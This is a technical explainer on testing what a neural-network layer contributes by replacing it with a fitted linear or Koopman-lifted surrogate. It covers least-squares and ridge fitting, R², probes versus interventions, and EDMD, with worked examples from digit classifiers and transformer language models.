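# Replacing a neural-network layer with a fitted linear surrogate to test what the layer contributes

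## The experiment and the terms needed to follow it

Layer replacement is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher replaces one layer with a simpler fitted map, leaves the rest of the network unchanged and measures how much worse the network performs. In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) replaced the third hidden layer of a handwritten-digit classifier with a fitted linear operator, and its test accuracy fell from 97.20% to 95.80%. The test set holds 10,000 images, so the replacement lost a net 140 correct answers, though it is not obvious what that loss shows about the layer.

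### What a linear surrogate removes

The plainest kind of neural network, a multilayer perceptron, turns one list of numbers (for a digit, the brightness of 784 pixels) into another (a score for each of the ten digits) through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b, then passes every resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function:

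F(x) = σ(Wx + b)

The entries of W and b are the layer's weights. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs agree with labelled examples, and then they stay fixed. The activations, which are the numbers a layer receives or outputs, change with every image. A hidden layer is any layer between the network's input and its output layer. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The final layer usually has no activation function.

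Accuracy is the share of examples the network labels correctly. Researchers measure it on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training, because a network with enough weights can match its training examples and still give "erratic results" on new ones, as the textbook section *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* warns. The surrogate has its own fitted weights, so researchers should test it on examples used neither to train the network nor to fit the surrogate.

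Without the activation function, depth would buy nothing. Put one purely linear layer after another and multiply out:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is again one matrix and one vector. The same holds for a hundred layers, and the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* concludes that adding such a hidden layer gains "nothing for our troubles". A ReLU between the two multiplications prevents this simplification because its graph bends at zero, and no single matrix can reproduce a bend.

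A linear surrogate is a map S(x) = Wx + b fitted to reproduce a layer's outputs from its inputs. (Mathematicians would call it affine, because of the b.) Once S replaces the layer, the matrix multiplication at the start of the next layer absorbs it, by the equation above. The altered network is therefore exactly a network with one fewer nonlinear step, and the experiment tests what that step contributes. The operator in the digit classifier is instead a lifted surrogate. It is linear in an enlarged set of features, which Aswani and colleagues computed with the help of extra trained layers, so it is not linear in the layer's own input.

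The surrogate's W generally differs from the layer's original W. A layer can also be linearized without fitting, by keeping the trained weights and replacing the activation function with the identity. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, do this to all the layers after a chosen one, which reduces the rest of the network to a product of matrices. A single ReLU shows how much the fitting matters. Suppose its input z is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The identity gives the wrong output for every negative input, and its mean squared error over all inputs is 1/6. The best-fitting line, z/2 + 1/4, has a mean squared error of 1/48, an eighth as large, and captures 80% of the variance in the output. If all the inputs were positive, the identity would match the ReLU exactly, and so would a line fitted to those inputs.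 How linear a layer is therefore depends on the data that reach it as well as on its weights.

### The test as a formula

Write the whole network as

f(x) = h(F(g(x)))

where F is the layer under test, g is everything before it and h everything after. Replacing F with a surrogate S gives

f_S(x) = h(S(g(x)))

and the replacement cost is the accuracy of f minus the accuracy of f_S, in percentage points. For the digit classifier it is 97.20 − 95.80 = 1.40 points.

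Since g does not change, S receives the same activations that F would have received, and every change in the network's output comes from the difference between S(g(x)) and F(g(x)). But the later layers h learned to work with F and have not adjusted to S. The drop in accuracy counts images newly wrong minus images newly right and ignores any error too small to change the label, so it can be zero even when activations inside the network change considerably.

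Much of the recent work tests transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer layer has an attention module, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The block's standard form is W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Balogh (2026) points out in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* that removing σ reduces the block to a single affine map, by the same algebra as before.

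Around each of these parts runs a residual connection, a path that adds the part's input to its output:

x ↦ x + F(x)

F then computes only a change to x. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the equation layer by layer to show that the activations at any layer equal the initial encoding of the text plus everything the network's parts have added up to that point. This affects how to interpret the drop in performance when a surrogate replaces a layer. Even if the surrogate for a feed-forward block is useless, the residual path still carries x to the next layer. A plain perceptron has no such path, so a useless surrogate cuts the later layers off from the image.

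Language models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and they are usually scored by perplexity. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 candidates, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20. In a language model, the rise in perplexity measures how much replacing a layer hurts prediction. The same rise means a larger increase in average loss when the starting perplexity is lower. Going from 20 to 21 adds about 0.05 to the average loss, while going from 50 to 51 adds about 0.02.

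### Four choices behind every result

The experimenter has to choose what to replace, the family of maps for the surrogate, the data and objective for fitting it, and the score to compare. Experiments that differ in any of these choices can find different drops in performance for the same network.

The replaced part can range from individual units to a whole transformer block. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces individual units within a layer. Aswani and colleagues replace one layer of a perceptron, including both the matrix multiplication and its ReLU. Balogh replaces a transformer's feed-forward block but keeps the attention. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) replaces a whole transformer block, including attention. It replaces the 218-million-parameter last block of the language model Mistral 7B with a linear map of 6.3 million parameters, which raises perplexity by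 1.71. If there is a residual connection, the result also depends on whether S has to reproduce F(x) or x + F(x). A linear map can copy x perfectly, so x + F(x) will tend to look more linear than F(x), even though the nonlinear part is the same.

The plain map Wx + b is the reference family of surrogates. Constants are less expressive because they don't depend on the input. Asiaee's framework allows both constants and affine functions of the remaining units. Lifted surrogates, which are linear in features computed from the input, are more expressive than the plain map. A more expressive family can replace the layer with less harm to the model's performance, but low harm is then weaker evidence that the layer is simple, because the features may compute part of what the layer computed.

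To fit a surrogate, researchers usually record the layer's inputs and outputs on some data and choose the surrogate that minimizes the squared distance between its outputs and the recorded ones. Balogh fits on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measures perplexity on other tokens from the same collection. Squared distance treats all errors alike, but some may affect the rest of the network greatly and others hardly at all. Asiaee's objective therefore weights each error by an estimate of its effect on the final loss.

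One can also score the surrogate before it goes back into the network. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) reports both R², the share of the variance of a block's outputs that the surrogate reproduces on data not used for fitting, and the change in perplexity after re-insertion. R² describes only the block, whereas the change in perplexity also depends on everything after it. Whipp gives perplexity changes as differences and Balogh gives them as percentages, so comparing them requires each model's original perplexity.

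### Probes, deletion and pruning

Linear probes are the older technique and the one most easily confused with linear surrogates, since both are fitted maps of the form Wx + b attached to a layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the correct label. They kept the probes from influencing the network and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last residual layer.

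A probe is fitted to predict a label and judged by its own accuracy, with the network unchanged, whereas a surrogate is fitted to predict the layer's output and judged by the network's accuracy when the surrogate replaces the layer. The difference matters because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Alain and Bengio's digit experiment comes close to showing this, since random layers in an untrained network reduced probe error from 8% to 2%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a clearer separation between what probes can decode and what affects the model's answer, using vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes decoded the count there accurately, but altering those activations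 had little effect. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses that interventions must then test.

Replacing a layer with a linear surrogate is an intervention, which is its main advantage over probing. It is unusual in removing only what the surrogate fails to reproduce. Deletion removes the layer's output entirely, or passes the input through unchanged, so it measures how much the network depends on the layer as a whole. Mean replacement, which substitutes the layer's average output for its real output on every input, is a less drastic form of deletion.

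Pruning uses some of the same operations, but its aim is a smaller network that works about as well. Researchers commonly retrain the network after pruning to recover what it lost, so the results are a poor guide to what the removed parts did. When Asiaee pruned the last feed-forward block of a small image transformer and then retrained, every method of selecting units, including random selection, ended within 0.7 points of the original 84.62% accuracy. The basic replacement test keeps the other weights fixed so that they cannot make up for the missing layer.

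### What a drop could mean

Suppose that replacing one layer with a linear surrogate lowers a network's score by 1 point, and replacing another lowers it by 20. The scores alone don't show which of three explanations accounts for the larger drop. The second layer may contribute more to the network's output, it may do something too complex for a linear map to approximate, or the fitting procedure may have produced a poor surrogate for it.

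How linear a layer is on the given data, how much the network depends on the layer's nonlinearity, and how much it depends on the layer at all are separate questions. If every unit in a ReLU layer receives positive inputs on every test image, the layer is exactly affine on those images. A linear surrogate can then replace it without changing the network's output, yet deleting the layer might ruin the classifier. A block in a residual network might instead be highly nonlinear but have almost no effect on later layers. No linear surrogate would fit that block well, but replacing it with one would still barely change the network's output.

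Aswani and colleagues offer two explanations for why the drop in accuracy differs between layers in an experiment on a small two-dimensional task. They first attribute the differences to the fitting routine, possibly to poorly chosen settings, and then suggest that a larger drop indicates a more complex transformation. Results from their digit classifier give some support to the first explanation. When they replaced the same third hidden layer, accuracy was 28.22% when the operator didn't use the enlarged features and 95.80% when it did, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 68.98 points to 1.40.

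## Fitting a linear surrogate by least squares

In the digit classifier, the drop in accuracy depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. A large drop is weak evidence about a layer unless the researcher knows that no better surrogate of the same kind exists. For maps of the form Wx + b, the researcher can know this because least squares has an exact solution.

### Recording inputs and outputs

The first step is to run data through the trained network, with all its weights frozen, and record the layer's input x and output y. Programmers do this with a forward hook, a function that runs whenever the layer runs and saves a copy of its activations. In a language model, each token gives one pair (x, y). Whipp records between 15,000 and 30,000 pairs for each feed-forward block of three small language models, fits the surrogate on most of them and keeps the last 20% for testing. In the smallest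 version of GPT-2, x and y are each a list of 768 numbers.

The test data matter because a linear map has so many weights. Each of the 768 outputs has its own regression with 769 unknowns (768 weights and an offset). With 769 tokens or fewer, a linear map could generally match every recorded output exactly, however nonlinear the block. More tokens reduce this overfitting but don't quite remove it. Balogh fits on 10,000 tokens in every model, which is only about four tokens per unknown in Pythia-2.8B, whose activations have 2,560 dimensions. If the part of the output that no linear map can capture behaved like random noise, then by standard regression theory the surrogate's error on new text would be about a third higher than the best linear map's. So too little data may cause some of the damage that linear surrogates do in that model.

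Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, record pairs in the same way for attention modules, using 256 samples of web text. An attention module draws on other positions in the text, but the surrogate receives only the activations at the token's own position. Part of the surrogate's error therefore comes from missing inputs and would remain even if the module were linear in everything it receives. Feed-forward blocks don't have this problem because they process each position separately.

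### Solving for W and b

The aim is to make the average squared distance between the surrogate's outputs and the recorded ones as small as possible:

minimize E‖y − (Wx + b)‖²

where E is the average over the recorded pairs. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher derive the solution in two steps. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = mean(y) − W mean(x)

so the best surrogate sends the average input to the average output. Substituting this b leaves only the deviations from the means, x̃ = x − mean(x) and ỹ = y − mean(y). The derivative with respect to W is then

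−2 E[ỹx̃ᵀ] + 2W E[x̃x̃ᵀ]

The average on the right is C_xx, the covariance matrix of the inputs. The one on the left is C_yx, which holds the covariance of every output with every input. Setting the derivative to zero gives W C_xx = C_yx, and hence

W = C_yx C_xx⁻¹

With one input and one output, W is their covariance divided by the variance of the input, which is the slope of an ordinary regression line. The squared error is convex in W and b, so no other linear map has a smaller squared error on the recorded pairs.

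The remaining error, y − Wx − b, is uncorrelated with every input. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) points out that the input still determines this error completely, even though it looks like a random disturbance when the inputs are random.

Appending a constant 1 to every input makes b one more column of W, so a single linear solve finds both. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *SHIFT-LLM* when they replace whole transformer blocks. They fit only the change F(x) that a block makes to x, which they argue is easier than fitting the full output x + F(x). With plain least squares, the two fits have identical errors, because if A is the best matrix for the change, then I + A is the best matrix for the full output, where I is the identity matrix. Only R² differs, because the two outputs have different variances.

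### The ridge penalty

The inverse C_xx⁻¹ doesn't exist if the inputs never vary in some direction, for instance because two activations are always equal. If they vary a little, the inverse exists but has enormous entries, and W then depends on accidents of the sample. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights:

minimize Σ‖y − (Wx + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here the sum runs over the N recorded pairs and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The solution becomes

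W = C_yx (C_xx + (λ/N) I)⁻¹

and the matrix in brackets always has an inverse when λ is positive.

Balogh computes the fit from a singular value decomposition of the inputs, which splits them into perpendicular directions, each with a number s that measures how much the data vary along it. Plain least squares multiplies by 1/s in each direction, and ridge regression multiplies by s/(s² + λ). With Balogh's λ of 0.01, the two factors are 0.1 and 0.09999 in a direction with s = 10, so the penalty changes almost nothing there. In a direction with s = 0.01, they are 100 and 0.99.

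The effect of a very strong penalty depends on what is fitted and what is penalized. Balogh fits the output of the feed-forward block and leaves b unpenalized, so a huge λ would shrink W to zero and turn the surrogate into mean replacement. Bahri and colleagues fit the change the block makes to x and penalize the offset as well, so a huge λ would amount to deleting the block. Moderate penalties also matter. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which replaces runs of consecutive transformer blocks with one matrix, reports that regularization improved accuracy on benchmark questions but raised perplexity. Anyone who tunes λ should use data kept apart from the final test.

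### What R² measures

On held-out pairs,

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − S(x)‖² / Σ‖y − mean(y)‖²

R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for mean replacement, and negative for a surrogate that does worse than the mean. Some papers, including one by Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, report the normalized error, 1 − R².

The sums in R² run over all outputs together, so outputs with a large variance dominate. If a layer has two outputs with variances 99 and 1, and the surrogate reproduces the first perfectly and the second not at all, R² is 0.99. In GPT-2's second feed-forward block, Whipp finds an overall R² of 0.95, but the median R² of the individual outputs is only 0.26. Most of the block's outputs are poorly fitted, so the overall R² doesn't mean that 95% of what the block does is linear.

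The estimates also vary with the sample. Whipp divided the text into five contiguous stretches and tested on each in turn after fitting on the other four. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so a random split would put closely related examples in both the fitting and test data. The standard deviation of R² between stretches averaged 0.024. For GPT-2's eleventh block, though, Whipp reports an R² of 0.67 from one run, 0.74 from a run with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 as the average over the five stretches. Whipp attributes the difference between the first two to sampling. Because the third is so far from both, a single R² for a poorly fitted block should have a wide margin of error.

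A surrogate with a high R² can still do a lot of damage in the network.

### One ReLU unit, three sets of inputs

A single ReLU unit is simple enough to work out by hand. Let its input z have a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The function splits into two parts:

max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2

The first part is a line. The second has the same value at z and −z, so it is uncorrelated with z when the inputs are symmetric around zero, and a line can reproduce only its average, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. The best line is therefore z/2 + 0.40. The variance of z/2 is 0.25 and that of |z|/2 is about 0.091, which gives

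R² = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.091) ≈ 0.73

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the averages needed to fit the line for any normal input. If the input has mean m and standard deviation s, the slope of the best line is the probability that the unit is on, and the intercept is s times the standard normal density at m/s. Moving the mean to 2 and keeping the standard deviation at 1 gives a slope of 0.977, an intercept of 0.054 and an R² of about 0.99. The unit is the same as before, but its inputs now rarely reach the bend.

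With the mean at −2, the unit is almost always off and R² falls to 0.09, but the squared error is about 0.005, the same as at +2. The errors are equal because the two cases are mirror images: max(z, 0) equals z + max(−z, 0), and a linear map reproduces the extra z exactly. R² differs because the output varies much more at +2 than at −2, where it hardly varies at all. A low R² therefore doesn't show that the unit's nonlinearity matters to the network, since at −2 even a constant would do nearly as well as the unit itself.

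In *From Alexnet to Transformers*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry in their affinity score, which measures how closely an affine map can turn the distribution of an activation function's inputs into the distribution of its outputs. They traced the asymmetry to the variance of the output. They prefer the score to R², partly because it always lies between 0 and 1. R² seems better for a replacement experiment, because a surrogate has to give the right output for each input, not just the right distribution of outputs. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y = 1 − 2|x|. Then y is also uniform between −1 and 1, so the affinity score is 1, but the best-fitting line is flat and R² is 0. A whole layer can compute a function like this, although a single ReLU can't.

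Engineers have long known that the best linear fit to a nonlinear system depends on the inputs. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* fits a line to the arctangent and gets a different slope for normal, uniform and sine-wave inputs, because least squares allows larger errors where inputs are rare. The effect can be large. For y = u³, the best slope is the average of u⁴ divided by the average of u². If the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, that slope is 3 for a normal distribution, 1.8 for a uniform one and 1.5 for a sine wave. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) treats this dependence as a consequence of using a model family too simple to contain the true system.

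For language models on ordinary text, the effect may be modest. Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and a block's R² differed from its value on Wikipedia text by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by about 0.20 at most. But all three sources are English prose, and program code or another language might shift the activations further.

### Other ways to obtain a linear map

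A Taylor expansion needs only one input, x₀:

S(x) = F(x₀) + J(x − x₀)

The Jacobian J is the matrix of the layer's derivatives at x₀. For the ReLU unit, the Taylor expansion is y = z at any positive input and y = 0 at any negative one, so its slope is never the 1/2 that best fits the whole distribution. A Taylor expansion is well suited to finding how a layer responds to small changes around one input, but it can be a poor surrogate for the data as a whole.

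Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies a variant to a whole language model. Golden freezes the model's nonlinear factors, such as the attention weights, at the values they take for one particular text. The remaining computation is linear in the input, and the resulting matrices reproduce the model's output for that text with a relative error of about one in a million. The match fails even for nearby inputs, so Golden has to compute new matrices for every text. The near-perfect match is not evidence that the model is almost linear, because for any single nonzero input some matrix gives exactly the right output. The matrices are instead useful for breaking one prediction down into contributions from the tokens before it.

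Belrose and Rigg need no recorded outputs at all. They compute the least-squares map from the layer's weights, on the assumption that the inputs are normally distributed with a known mean and covariance. Take a block of the form W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ and write z = W₁x + b₁ for the numbers that enter the activation function. If x is normal, so is z, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(σ(zᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(zᵢ, xⱼ) · E[σ′(zᵢ)]

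where σ′ is the derivative of σ. Put this into W = C_yx C_xx⁻¹ and the covariance of the inputs cancels, leaving

W = W₂ D W₁

D is a diagonal matrix that holds the average derivative of each unit. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so each diagonal entry of D is the probability that the unit is on, as in the one-unit example. Replacing the activation function with the identity without refitting amounts to setting every diagonal entry to 1. The offset b follows from the means, as before.

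Belrose and Rigg chose the normal distribution because it assumes the least about the data once the mean and covariance are fixed. They argue that this keeps the map from overfitting to quirks of the training set. For handwritten digits, they used a mixture of normal distributions, one for each digit, and combined the covariances within and between the classes. When they trained a small ReLU network with one hidden layer, the share of variance that the linear map left unexplained began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000. A quadratic map fitted well throughout and still explained over 95% of the variance at the end. These figures are for synthetic inputs drawn from the mixture, so the fit to real digits could differ.

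Their second test used real images. They found the directions in the 784-dimensional image space to which the linear map responds most strongly and removed them from every test image. Removing four directions brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. So the linear map had picked out features the network depends on. Because the test altered the images and left the layer in place, it doesn't measure how much performance would drop if the linear map replaced the layer. The method is suited to estimating how linear a layer would be on inputs that share the data's mean and covariance but have no finer structure. Belrose and Rigg leave open whether the derivation extends usefully beyond normal distributions and their mixtures.

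### Fitting to something other than the activations

The least-squares surrogate has the smallest squared error, but it need not be the linear map that best preserves the network's performance. Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced a quarter of the language model Llama 2 7B with a matrix. When they fitted the matrix by least squares, the average benchmark score was 40.7, compared with 45.3 for the original model. They also fitted a matrix to minimize the cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. This objective has no exact solution, so they used gradient descent, and the score was 41.9. The performance drop measured with a least-squares surrogate is thus an upper bound on the drop with the best linear map. Asiaee's loss-weighted objective is an attempt to get closer to that smallest drop.

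One can also freeze every other weight and train W and b on the network's final loss instead of on the layer's outputs. This is the right way to test whether any linear map in that position would let the network do its task. But the surrogate can then learn things that the original layer never did, so the result can be a misleading measure of what that layer contributes. In Whipp's experiment with GPT-2's second block, the least-squares surrogate raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.77. After 200 steps of training on the final loss, perplexity was 6.92 below that of the untouched model.

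The surrogate was adapting to the style of Wikipedia, which GPT-2 had never been trained on, so the improvement did not come from linearizing the block. Whipp checked this by training the original block for the same 200 steps, which lowered perplexity by 20.70. The surrogate's perplexity was 13.78 higher than this control's. Whipp takes the 0.77 gap as the measure of how faithfully the surrogate imitates the block, and the 13.78 gap as a sign of how much more the full block can learn. That seems right, and only the 0.77 gap bears on what the block was doing in the trained model.

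### When a bad fit looks like nonlinearity

Gradient descent can also minimize the ordinary squared error, and it reaches the same W and b as the formula if it runs long enough, but this can be very slow. Whipp found that a linear layer fitted to GPT-2's second block this way had an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 training steps, while the exact solution had an R² of 0.95. Anyone who had only the trained layer would have concluded that the block was strongly nonlinear.

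Gradient descent is slow here because the inputs are ill-conditioned, meaning they vary enormously in some directions and hardly at all in others. The condition number of C_xx is the ratio of the largest variance along any direction to the smallest, and for this block it is about 30 million. Each gradient step shrinks the error in the weights along a direction by a fraction proportional to the variance there. The step size has to be small enough to keep the weights from diverging along the highest-variance direction, so the weights along low-variance directions barely change.

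An example with two input directions shows the effect. The inputs have variances of 1 and 0.0001, and the layer is linear with weights of 1 and 100, so both directions contribute equally to the output variance. With a step size of 1, gradient descent finds the first weight in a single step. The error in the second weight shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so 74% of it remains after 3,000 steps. R² is then 0.73, the same as for the ReLU unit with standard normal inputs, even though this layer is exactly linear.

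Whipp's layer needed about 50,000 steps to converge, far fewer than one might expect from a condition number of 30 million, presumably because the weakest directions add little to the output. The exact solution also needs care, because 32-bit arithmetic carries about seven significant digits and inverting a covariance matrix with such a condition number can lose all of them. Balogh gives 10⁷ to 10⁸ as typical condition numbers for transformer activations and avoids the inversion by decomposing the recorded inputs directly.

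Unfinished training is especially misleading when a researcher compares a linear surrogate with a more flexible one. Whipp also fitted a layer that adds products of input features to the linear map. This layer's structure happens to suit ill-conditioned inputs, and it came close to its final R² within about 3,000 steps. In a comparison at that point, the products would have appeared to raise R² by about 0.70, but they raise it by 0.002 over the exact linear solution.

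## Surrogates that are linear in an enlarged set of features

Products of input features added almost nothing to the fit of GPT-2's second block, but they can matter a great deal in other networks. In *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024) replaced all the nonlinear hidden layers of a small digit classifier with a single linear map, and the network labelled 79.71% of test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 93.54% when the map also received the squares and products of its inputs. The idea of fitting a linear map to an enlarged set of features comes from the study of dynamical systems.

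### Koopman's idea

A dynamical system is a rule F that turns the current state x, a list of numbers, into the next state F(x). A layer, or several layers in a row, can play the part of F, with the incoming activations as the current state and the outgoing ones as the next. In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed following functions of the state instead of the state itself. Such a function g, known as an observable, assigns a number to every state. It might be the first coordinate, or the square of the first coordinate. The Koopman operator 𝒦 turns g into a new function, whose value at x is the value that g will have one step later:

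(𝒦g)(x) = g(F(x))

This operator is linear however nonlinear F is, because for any observables g and h and any numbers a and b,

(ag + bh)(F(x)) = a g(F(x)) + b h(F(x))

Even a system with one variable has infinitely many independent observables, but we can compute with only a finite list of them.

Sometimes a short list is enough. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015) give an example, inspired by earlier work of Tu and colleagues, in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*. With particular numbers filled in, it is

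x₁ ↦ 0.9x₁
x₂ ↦ 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁²

The squared term makes the system nonlinear. Now track z = x₁² as a third variable. Since x₁ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, its square shrinks by a factor of 0.81, and the system becomes

x₁ ↦ 0.9x₁
x₂ ↦ 0.5x₂ + 0.31z
z ↦ 0.81z

Every equation is now linear. Starting from x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so that z = x₁² = 4, one step gives x₁ = 1.8, x₂ = 1.74 and z = 3.24, which is still x₁². However many steps the system runs, the only nonlinear operation is computing the initial z.

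The example works because the list x₁, x₂, x₁² is closed, meaning that each function's next value is a linear combination of functions on the list. Adding x₂² would break this, because its next value involves x₁²x₂ and x₁⁴, which are not on the list. Enlarging a list therefore does not necessarily bring it nearer to closure, as *Generalizing Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021) warns. Brunton and colleagues argue that closed finite lists that include the state itself are rare, and that no system with several isolated fixed points has one.

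The functions in a layer's surrogate only have to be rich enough to express the layer's outputs, which is a much weaker requirement than forming a closed list. The network applies the surrogate only once, so the surrogate doesn't have to predict the next value of z.

### Extended dynamic mode decomposition

The usual way to fit a finite version of the operator is extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), which Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014) introduced in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*. It starts from pairs (x, y) with y = F(x), like the ones a forward hook records. The researcher chooses a dictionary, which is a list of L functions, and evaluates all of them on every input and every output. This step, known as lifting, turns x into a longer vector ψ(x) and y into ψ(y). Least squares then finds the L × L matrix K that best predicts the lifted output from the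 lifted input:

minimize Σ‖ψ(y) − Kψ(x)‖²

The solution has the same form as the one for a plain linear surrogate:

K = [Σ ψ(y)ψ(x)ᵀ] [Σ ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ]⁺

The plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when some of the dictionary functions are redundant. It remains to read the output back. If the dictionary contains the coordinates of the state, a matrix P that picks out those entries recovers y from ψ(y), and the surrogate is

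S(x) = PKψ(x)

Because Pψ(y) = y, multiplying the formula for K by P replaces ψ(y) with y:

PK = [Σ yψ(x)ᵀ] [Σ ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ]⁺

Regressing y on ψ(x) gives exactly this result, so for a single replacement, lifting the outputs makes no difference and EDMD amounts to ordinary least squares with nonlinear features. Sugishita and colleagues accordingly keep only the part of K that predicts the coordinates.

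The result depends heavily on the dictionary. Williams and colleagues show that if the dictionary holds only the state's coordinates, the method reduces to dynamic mode decomposition, which fits one matrix that maps each state to the next. Adding a constant function gives the map Wx + b. For richer dictionaries, they recommend polynomials or radial basis functions, among others, but leave the best choice an open question.

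Adding functions to a dictionary can't worsen the fit to the recorded pairs, because least squares can always give the new functions a weight of zero. Replacing the coordinates with other functions can worsen it. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) predicted each layer's activations in the language model Qwen2.5-3B from those of the layer before, using one operator for all the layers. A linear map had a relative error of 0.190, and assuming that the activations don't change gave an error of 0.245. The best of their lifts with a Gaussian kernel was worse than both, with an error of 0.64. The kernel features didn't include the coordinates themselves, which may be part of the reason.

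The other obstacle is the number of terms. With 20 inputs there are 231 terms up to second order (a constant, 20 coordinates, and 210 squares and products) and 1,771 up to third order. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, Belrose and Rigg count 307,720 squares and products, whose covariance matrix would have about 95 billion entries. They could not solve for the quadratic map exactly, so they refined an approximate solution by gradient descent. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) derives the features from the activation function instead of using a general list of products. It approximates the activation function by a ratio of polynomials, splits that ratio into simple terms and constructs features for each.

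### One operator for all the hidden layers

Sugishita and colleagues kept the problem manageable by using a narrow network. It takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, passes them through five 20-unit hidden layers and outputs ten scores. A ReLU follows every hidden layer except the first, and the output layer has none. They took the activations of the first hidden layer as x and those of the fifth as y, so a single operator replaced everything nonlinear in the network.

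They tried dictionaries of polynomials and of Gaussian radial basis functions. Each radial basis function has the form exp(−0.001‖x − c‖²), where c is a centre they picked at random from the recorded inputs. These dictionaries also contained the coordinates. The original network's accuracy was 95.62%, and the surrogates gave the following results on 10,000 test images.

| Dictionary | Functions | Accuracy | Replacement cost (points) |
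|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, first order | 21 | 79.71% | 15.91 |
| Polynomial, up to second order | 231 | 93.54% | 2.08 |
| Radial basis functions | 231 | 94.69% | 0.93 |
| Polynomial, up to third order | 1,771 | 95.67% | −0.05 |
| Radial basis functions | 1,771 | 96.01% | −0.39 |

Only the first-order dictionary gives a surrogate that is linear in the layer's inputs. Since the first hidden layer and the output layer have no activation function, this surrogate turns the entire network into one affine map from pixels to scores. The 15.91-point drop in accuracy is probably larger than a linear surrogate has to cause, because least squares fits the surrogate to the layer's activations, not to the correct labels. A linear classifier trained directly on the labels usually gets about 92% of these digits right, although it uses all the pixels rather than only the 20 numbers that the first hidden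 layer outputs.

The larger dictionaries supply the nonlinearity, so the accuracies measure how much nonlinearity is enough, and of what kind. Second-order terms recover 13.83 of the 15.91 points, and 231 radial basis functions do better than 231 polynomial terms.

Sugishita and colleagues also tested whether much higher orders helped. They used a compressed tensor format to fit dictionaries in which each of the 20 inputs could have an exponent of up to 4, which makes about 95 trillion functions. A maximum exponent of 3 was roughly enough to predict the activations well. They infer that the network doesn't need higher-order nonlinearity, but they use "higher-order" loosely, because even the dictionary with exponents up to 2 contains products of all 20 inputs. The smaller dictionaries in the table are better evidence, since they limit the total order of each term.

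Accurate surrogates can be large. The third-order one has 1,771 × 20 = 35,420 fitted numbers, about 22 times as many as the 1,600 weights in the four matrices it replaces.

### Can a surrogate beat the original?

With 1,771 radial basis functions, the altered network labelled 39 more test images correctly than the original. The choice of fitting data may explain why an imitation outperformed the original. Sugishita and colleagues fitted the operator only on the 58,052 training images, out of 60,000, that the network had classified correctly. Selecting those images requires the true labels, so the fit uses information that imitating the network alone would not provide. It also excludes activations that led to a wrong answer. When the original misclassifies a test image, the surrogate's output depends on its fit to similar images that the original classified correctly, and this may be enough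 to correct the mistake.

The filter is only one possible explanation. A least-squares fit with a limited dictionary also smooths the function it approximates, which could remove some mistakes even if the fitting data included every image. The difference could also be luck. Suppose exactly one of the two networks was right on each of 400 test images. Chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about 20 images in either direction, so a difference of 39 would be suggestive but not conclusive.

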